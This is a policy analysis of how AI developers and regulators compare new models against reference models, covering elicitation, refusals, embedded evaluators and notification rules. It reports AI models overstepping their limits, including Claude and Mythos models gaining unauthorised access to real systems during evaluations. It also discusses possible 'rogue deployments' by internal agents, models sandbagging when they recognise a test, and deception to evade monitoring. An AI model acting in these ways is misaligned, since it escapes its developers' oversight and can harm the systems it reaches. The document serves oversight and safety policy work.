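The developer needs what the EU Code calls "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. This favours the developer's own models, because a developer may not know what filters surround a rival's model or whether the rival has changed it since the last test.

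It also helps if the developer can still run the reference model, because tests improve and a score on last year's test can't be compared directly with a score on this year's. If the old model is no longer available, the developer has to give the new model the old test, which may be too easy for it.

The reference model should resemble the new one in how people will use it. Two models may score the same when tested in chat, but if only the new one will control a computer for hours, the old one's safety record is weak evidence of how safe the new one is. The reference should also have had a proper assessment of its own. Otherwise, finding that the new model is about as dangerous as the reference doesn't establish how dangerous either one is.

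Finally, the developer shouldn't choose the reference because it gives a convenient result. This can happen without bad intentions. Suppose five rival models are equally capable, and the developer tests each on 200 tasks, so that each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of five such scores will on average be too high by:

1.16 × 3.5 ≈ 4 points

A developer that takes the top scorer as "the best rival model" therefore understates its own improvement by about 4 points. It can avoid most of this bias by choosing the reference model with one set of runs and measuring it with another. The simplest protection against deliberate selection is to name the reference models before the new model's results are in.

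No common choice meets every condition. The developer's last release is well understood and easy to run, but it may have been tested only lightly. A downloadable model is easy to run and hard for its maker to change secretly, but it may be far weaker than the new model. A rival's best model is often the closest in ability but also the one the developer knows least about. Using several reference models is therefore safer than searching for a perfect one, as long as the developer reports the results for all of them.

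### Meta's reference class

Meta uses several references and chooses them early. For each frontier model, Meta outlines the abilities it expects, how it plans to release the model, the kinds of input and output, the intended uses and the likely computing needs. It compares this outline with its own models and other developers' available models. Comparable models form an estimated "reference class", which Meta uses to anticipate the new model's risks, the assessments it will need and the safeguards that might work.

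Meta then compares the new model's performance during development with what it expects from the class. It also watches for the abilities its threat scenarios depend on, such as mapping a complex computer network. Findings from either check can prompt further evaluations. Meta also tests the models in the class and promises to include their results in the preparedness report that accompanies a release. Those results cover refusals and behavioural tendencies as well as capability.

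This arrangement has several strengths. Meta makes its initial choice of references before it knows how the new model will score, and one odd reference can't determine the result. Meta also matches models on their use and tools, which a comparison of benchmark scores would leave out.

But the description sets no minimum size for the class and no deadline for changing it. If a model turns out stronger than planned, Meta could decide it belongs in a class of stronger models, where it looks unremarkable. It is also unclear whether exceeding a class means beating its average or its best member. If the members score 48, 53, 56 and 67 on a test and the new model scores 63, it is 7 points above the average but 4 below the best. Publishing the original list, along with any later changes and the reasons for them, would remove much of the doubt.

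Tracking against expectations can also miss a very large gain if Meta planned for it, because the model has then performed as expected. The separate watch for dangerous abilities should catch this, and Meta sets its risk thresholds by threat scenarios, so a badly chosen class doesn't by itself make a dangerous model acceptable. But it could delay the tests that would reveal the danger.

### The same test for both models

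To compare two models fairly, testers must give both the same tasks, equivalent tools, and enough computing time, and put equal effort into eliciting each model's performance. If the aim is to compare abilities, they should also remove the safeguards from both.

Suppose the reference model scored 50 last year. Since then, testers have built better tools, which would raise its score to 62. The new model scores 56 with the old tools and 69 with the new ones. The step is 6 points with the old tools and 7 with the new ones, but a developer that copies the old score from last year's report gets:

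69 − 50 = (69 − 62) + (62 − 50) = 7 + 12 = 19 points

The company in the first example would call this a large jump, although 12 of the 19 points come from the tools. Tools can make more difference than the model, as when Opus 4.6 with experimental tools sped up a kernel more than Mythos Preview did with standard tools.

The comparison can also understate the new model's progress. Developers often test a new model in a hurry before release, while users and testers have had months to learn how to get the best results from the old one. If the new model has only the old tools and the reference model has the new ones, the new model scores 56 and the reference 62, so a real advance looks like a decline. This mistake is more dangerous than overstating progress because the developer can get an exemption as a result.

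The number of attempts matters just as much. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each task in a set will solve about 20 percent of them with one try each, and about 89 percent at least once with ten independent tries each (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Meta's first screening for cyberattacks allows ten attempts, so its results can't be compared with single-attempt scores from someone else's report.

Testers can put equal effort into both models while using different settings for each. A prompt tuned for the new model may work poorly on the old one, and a time limit that suits a fast model may cut off a slow one. Meta's elicitation practice is a reasonable guide. Meta gives agents a tool setup suited to the task and a generous budget, up to the maximum context length or until performance stops improving. Its staff then check the transcripts for failures that would have been easy to fix. Doing this for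 the reference model as well as the new one takes more work and compute, which is presumably why developers are tempted to reuse old scores.

Differences in training can distort the result even if both models are given the same test. A model does better on a benchmark if its developer has trained it on similar problems. To reduce this effect, Meta keeps some of its safety evaluations away from the teams that train its models, but no developer can make its rivals do the same.

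### When the reference refuses

A rival's public version usually has safeguards, and these can hide its ability. If it refuses a share *r* of the questions, whatever their difficulty, and testers count refusals as failures:

measured score = (1 − *r*) × true score

Suppose the rival's model could answer 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly but refuses 40 percent of them. If it refuses easy and hard questions at the same rate, it scores 42 percent. The developer's new model, tested without safeguards, scores 70 percent and appears to be 28 points ahead, although the two are equally capable. Leaving out the refused questions doesn't reliably fix this, because the rival's model may refuse the hardest and most dangerous ones.

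Safeguards on the new model hide a gain in ability. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5, scored about as well as the older Opus 4.8. An outsider who could test only Fable 5 might have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress in hacking, even though Mythos 5 was far ahead. Fable 5's score was a useful measure of what ordinary users could do with the model, as long as the safeguards held, but it badly understated the model's ability.

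Removing safeguards for a test also creates dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Mowshowitz, the models in the misconfigured evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. A fair comparison of hacking ability therefore needs both strict isolation and the developer's permission, and few outsiders can get both.

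### Comparisons by outsiders

In autumn 2024, the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, comparing it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) mostly gives the upgraded model's score beside that of the best reference model. On the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the upgraded model succeeded 36 percent of the time and the best reference 29 percent. On the US institute's public hacking challenges, it solved 32.5 percent and the best reference 35 percent. The two teams tested the same field within weeks of each other, but only one found an improvement over the best reference. Comparing the new model with the best of three references also shows whether it outperforms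 the strongest existing models, which is a harder test than whether it improves on its predecessor.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Which models did better depends on how one weighs refusals against wrong answers. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact like-for-like comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better. Even developers that cooperate may therefore not elicit each other's models equally well.

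METR's recent work shows how hard it is to find good tasks and references for the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved partway through development) and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR judged the advance "roughly on-trend", and a little additional evidence from Anthropic supported this.

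An early checkpoint is a questionable reference because a model usually improves as its development continues. If the finished Mythos Preview was stronger than the checkpoint, the test overstated how much Mythos 5 improved on it. The test could also have understated the improvement, because METR couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with the tasks it used. The results don't show which error was larger. The missing upper limit also makes Mythos 5 a weaker reference for later models, since a model that is "no more capable than Mythos 5" on those tasks may still be much more capable on harder ones.

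To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that studies AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, in which it could see the model's reasoning. These included an open-ended research task and a task that required the model to speed up the training of a small language model. With 212 benchmarks, no single odd result can dominate the comparison with older models. But if Anthropic had elicited the older models' capabilities less thoroughly, all the benchmark comparisons could share the same bias, and METR would have had little chance of noticing it from the scores alone.

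### When the strongest model is unreleased

Suppose the company in the first example develops its models over ten months. The table shows the highest hacking score among models available inside the company and among those available to the public, with the change since the previous date.

| Month | Best model inside | Change for staff | Company's best public model | Change for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
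| January | 54 | – | 54 | – |
| April | 64 | +10 | 54 | 0 |
| July | 73 | +9 | 54 | 0 |
| October | 73 | 0 | 72 | +18 |

When the company releases its new model in October, it scores 18 points higher than the last public model. This overstates how new the model's capabilities are to the company, whose staff have worked with an equally capable model since July and have had time to learn how such a model behaves. The public gets the whole increase at once, after nine months without any. A rule that responds only to releases would also have triggered nothing in April and July, when the company's ability to automate research and its risk of losing control of a model were growing.

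Staff experience with an unreleased model is relevant evidence. But if the company uses that model as the reference and reports "no step" in October, the comparison shouldn't excuse the release from outside tests unless someone has assessed the unreleased model just as thoroughly. Even then, a model that is safe when a few thousand monitored employees use it may not be safe when millions of strangers do. It makes more sense to compare each internal model with earlier internal ones to decide when to strengthen controls inside the company, and to compare a release with public models to decide how much change the world needs to prepare for.

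Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers Model 2 and another unreleased model, Model 1, which by Mowshowitz's account was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Axios quotes the company as finding a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks. Anthropic didn't plan to release either model, so the public would never have learned about them under a rule based on releases. The report appeared on 14 August and described the situation as of 15 July. Mowshowitz thinks that delay has become long at the current pace.

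The report's treatment of automated research also shows how much a public summary can omit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR was allowed to read. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Below two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

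METR's later estimate depended heavily on the reference group. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is partly an effect of weak references, like the 12 points that came from better tools. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, other companies' scores are a poor guide to its progress.

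### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider can compare a release with an unreleased model only if the developer grants access to both. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because a model may cause serious harm inside a company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, which a test of the model can't reveal, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which had causes much earlier in development.

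METR had already gained some of this access in the spring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. An evaluator with access to all four companies can also test their strongest models under the same conditions, which no single company can do.

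METR examined Anthropic more closely in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. Anthropic wants evaluators to see evidence that it can't publish for commercial or security reasons, and to report their conclusions.

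The evaluators can then check which references the company used and whether it elicited their capabilities properly. Readers still have to trust the evaluators on the details. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than redacting without saying so, because readers know where the argument has gaps.

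OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, evaluation and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

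Apollo's and Transluce's projects study how models behave, so neither is designed to measure how far OpenAI's strongest internal model is ahead of its public ones, but their findings could improve such a measurement. If Apollo finds that a model holds back when it recognises a test, the model's capability scores may be too low, and so may any gap between models calculated from them. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell which models and stages of development Apollo could examine.

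Embedded evaluators could also publish the gap between a company's strongest internal model and its strongest public one, in index points and by area of risk. Competitors would learn something about how fast the company is moving, but nothing about how it trained the model. The public would learn of a jump in capability in the month it happened, and outsiders could check a developer's later claim that a release involved no such jump.

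## When a comparison should lead to notifying authorities

A government may need to know about a large gain in capability sooner, and in more detail, than the public does. If a new model can break into well-defended systems, officials need time to protect those systems before others have a similar model.

A large step up from earlier models can lead to more testing inside the company, a report to a regulator, or a warning to other governments. Weak evidence is enough to justify more testing, because a false alarm wastes only the company's time and money. A report to a regulator takes up officials' attention and may reveal trade secrets. A warning to other governments needs stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could start a panic or push a rival country to speed up its own work. But it can't wait for proof, because a warning is most useful before any harm has happened.

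More testing is already common in company policies and the EU Code. Duties to report to regulators also exist, but most begin only when a model goes on the market or has caused harm. No law or treaty requires a government to warn other governments that a company in its territory has made a large advance.

### What the EU Code requires when a model changes

Developers that have signed the Code must decide in advance when they will run quick evaluations of a model. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the timing on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model uses to answer, or what it can do with its tools. Depending on the results, the developer may have to test more widely or repeat the full risk assessment.

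A report to the AI Office depends instead on whether the developer's earlier safety argument still holds. The developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risk. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools. The developer therefore compares the model with its description in the last report, and a gain matters only if it weakens the argument. A large improvement in translation does not require a new report, but a small gain in virology might if the earlier argument relied on the model failing at a particular laboratory step.

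| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New model | AI Office gets the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market |
| Deliberate change that requires an update and will reach the market | Developer finishes the new assessment and report before it does |
| Other grounds for an update | Within a "reasonable" time after the developer learns of them |
| Developer confirms an updated report | AI Office gets it within five business days |
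| Developer needs more time and the AI Office accepts its good faith | Up to 15 more business days, with an interim report straight away |

The six-monthly updates for a developer's most capable models are in addition to this. A developer can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

Model Reports must also describe material changes to the "systemic risk landscape", meaning developments that affect how to assess or reduce these risks. The Code's examples concern methods rather than scores, and include a scaling law that suggests new ways to improve models, a much more efficient architecture, and model reasoning that people find harder to read. This duty is useful because a new method can lead to jumps in many later models, which a comparison between two existing models wouldn't reveal.

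The main weakness is timing. A Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so a model that only staff use can be far ahead of the public ones for months without a report. Two forecasts partly make up for this. Each Model Report must outline how the developer's future models may differ in ability from its current ones. The developer's safety framework must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its existing models has reached. If a private model reaches a new tier a year early, the developer arguably has to correct the estimate and give the AI Office the corrected version within five business days of confirming it. However, the Code allows time ranges and probability distributions, so a forecast could be vague enough that it would never need correcting.

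The AI Act itself requires an earlier notice. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. But the notice only establishes that the model belongs to the regulated class. A developer could send the same notice whether the model is a small advance over earlier models or an enormous one.

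### Meta's expedited updates

Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from models its own staff use and promises to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It also promises faster updates if it identifies an "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in capabilities relevant to its framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These updates presumably go to the same authorities as the summaries, whereas Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models leads to a publication. So a capability gain can lead to a report even if Meta hasn't released the model and nobody has been harmed.

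Meta doesn't name the authorities, set a deadline or say how it measures the increase. The word "unprecedentedly" is also a problem, because it sets the threshold at the fastest earlier rate of progress. Suppose Meta's record is a gain of 4 points a month on some index. A series of models that gains 3.5 points a month for half a year ends up 21 points higher without breaking the record. Each new record also makes the next one harder to set, so a company becomes less likely to send another update just after its fastest advance.

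Meta could fix this by adding a limit on the total gain since its last report. Its rules for public releases already work in a similar way. Meta publishes a new preparedness report, again "as appropriate", when a significant update uses substantially more computing than the last version that had a published report. Small increases over several releases would therefore eventually add up to a substantial one, but this rule doesn't cover models that stay inside the company.

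### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
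- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it requires the model to have behaved badly. A model that finds hundreds of unknown software flaws during a test, as instructed, has done nothing on the list, even if it far outperforms its predecessor. The words "materially increased" imply a comparison, but the law doesn't specify the baseline.

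New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Its amended definition of an incident largely follows California's, so a capability gain that has caused no harm is not reportable in either state. The bill that the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader and covered some events that only gave evidence of increased risk, such as the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls. Even under that bill, a better test result would not have been an incident. The EU Code's incident deadlines start only after something has gone wrong, and they range from two days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

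California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. A capability gain that changed the assessment could appear in a summary, though by then it might be nearly three months old.

### Astra in August

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI also planned to test the model with "relevant government agencies", but it didn't name any agency or country.

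A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The US government was still working out its process for reviewing models before release. Its draft referred to "state of the art" models without defining the term, so companies couldn't tell which comparison would bring a model under review.

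Astra's rating depended on what it could do, not on a comparison with an earlier model. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra would have met this test even if its predecessor had met it too. OpenAI did mention that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated High, so readers could see that Astra might be the first to go further.

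OpenAI relied more on comparisons when it confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra did much better than Sol at exploiting 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, it used previously unknown flaws to build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These tests are much closer than the V8 comparison to what the threshold describes.

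OpenAI also used comparisons to argue that Astra was safe enough to release. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and Sol refused 59 percent. This large improvement over Sol doesn't make Astra's refusals sufficient. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore relies on further safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring.

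OpenAI uses an earlier model, Sol, as an internal trigger. If a model is "of Sol capability or higher", OpenAI requires its new monitoring whenever the model has tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Sol's capability stays fixed as later models improve, so a regulator could use similar wording to define when authorities should be notified.

### Cryptography in December

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". Before telling the public, they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

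Officials had already issued a warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and two other US bodies disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). So the US warned Britain through an existing intelligence relationship that most countries don't have.

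The companies reported specific weaknesses, as security researchers routinely do when they find a flaw. The joint statement doesn't present them as a jump in capability or compare the unreleased models with earlier ones. Outsiders can make only a rough comparison. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those attacks affected no systems in use, but the weaknesses the companies reported later concern algorithms that are in use. The difference may reflect a large improvement between models, or the companies may have chosen different targets or spent much more computing time on them.

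A rule based only on test scores could easily miss discoveries like these, so developers should report dangerous findings as well as large gains in scores.

The secrecy also caused problems. On 30 November, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and it was unclear at first whether the official warning referred to the same work. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of seemingly mixed messages during which cryptocurrencies fell sharply. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had issued a single statement with no technical details. An authority that accepts confidential reports therefore needs to plan what it will tell everyone else.

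That same week, a comparison did lead to a public warning. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* urged organisations to reassess their cyber risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the institute had its own test, British officials could judge the advance without relying on a developer's account of its private models.

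### What a foreign government can't see

A foreign government can test a released model but usually not the private one that came before it. If a developer claims that a release isn't a large step because its staff were already using an equally capable model, the foreign government can't check. It also can't tell when a large step happens inside the company. The developer wants to protect its trade secrets, and its own government may see the advance as a national advantage, so both have reasons not to disclose it. An international trigger for notification therefore needs a comparison point that other countries can verify.

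States could agree on a shared reference, such as a downloadable model that all of them can run, and compare every new model with it. Everyone could then check the reference model's score. But the new model's score would still come from the developer, and the states would have to replace the reference once new models far surpassed it.

A trusted inspector could measure both models. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that this is practical, but a foreign government would also have to trust that the inspector is independent of the company and the company's home country. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't create such an inspector. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which an external auditor or evaluator checks whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board.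 The companies have agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). As Mascellino describes the job, it doesn't include measuring the change from one model to the next or telling a foreign government about it.

The remaining option is a declared list, on which developers would register every model above an agreed level of ability, released or not, with its scores and the date. Leaving a model off the list would be risky because employees could report the omission, and a later release far above the developer's last entry would be hard to explain. Inspectors could check a few entries at random, which would require much less access than inspecting everything.

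### Testing a sample rule

A rule could require a developer to notify its regulator within 15 days if any of its models, released or not, scores at least 10 points above a reference model on an agreed hacking test. The regulator would then decide whether to warn other governments. The reference could be the developer's own previous model or the highest-scoring model on a declared list.

Officials must be notified when a model scores at least 10 points above the highest declared score, and that model then joins the list of declared models. Each case below starts with a highest declared score of 60, and all scores are exact.

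| Case | Scores | Notices needed | Reference: developer's previous model | Reference: highest declared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large private step | 60 → 78 | 1 | 1 correct notice | 1 correct notice |
| Run of small steps | 60 → 64 → 68 → 72 → 76 → 80 | 1, at 72 | 1 miss | 1 correct notice |
| Laggard catching up | 35 → 47 → 59 | 0 | 2 false alarms | No notice |

When models are compared with the developer's previous model, two of the three notices are false alarms, and officials miss one of the two advances they needed to hear about. If the rule covered only released models, they also wouldn't learn of the large private step until that model's release. Using the declared list produces no errors, but this is partly by definition, because the same list determines which notices are needed.

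Chance variation in real test scores would add errors under either version. In the earlier example of a 200-task test, chance alone puts a new model at least 10 points ahead of an equally capable one about 2 percent of the time. If the results are independent, a developer that tests 40 internal versions a year would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Repeating the test before sending a notice would prevent most false alarms, and 15 days should be long enough to repeat it.

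A confidential list could also keep a developer from knowing that it is exempt. If one developer has privately declared a score of 78, a second whose model reaches 72 can't be told that it is exempt without revealing its competitor's progress. To avoid this, the regulator could have developers send it every score above some fixed level, then make the comparisons itself.

The lagging developer's notices may not be false alarms either. If it plans to publish its model's weights, a score of 59 could matter more than a 60 from a competitor's model with good safeguards. A sensible version of the rule would also require notice before any developer releases the weights of a model above a fixed score, however small the increase in score.

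### Shared alerts in the Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and others can still sign. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

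The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call rapid alert systems essential. They recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

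A large capability gain could reasonably count as a precursor signal, but the declaration doesn't define the term, name a reference model or set a deadline for an alert. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA thinks the Call has no effective means of enforcement. In the White House accord, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Mascellino describes no arrangement for them to alert each other or foreign governments to a jump in capability.
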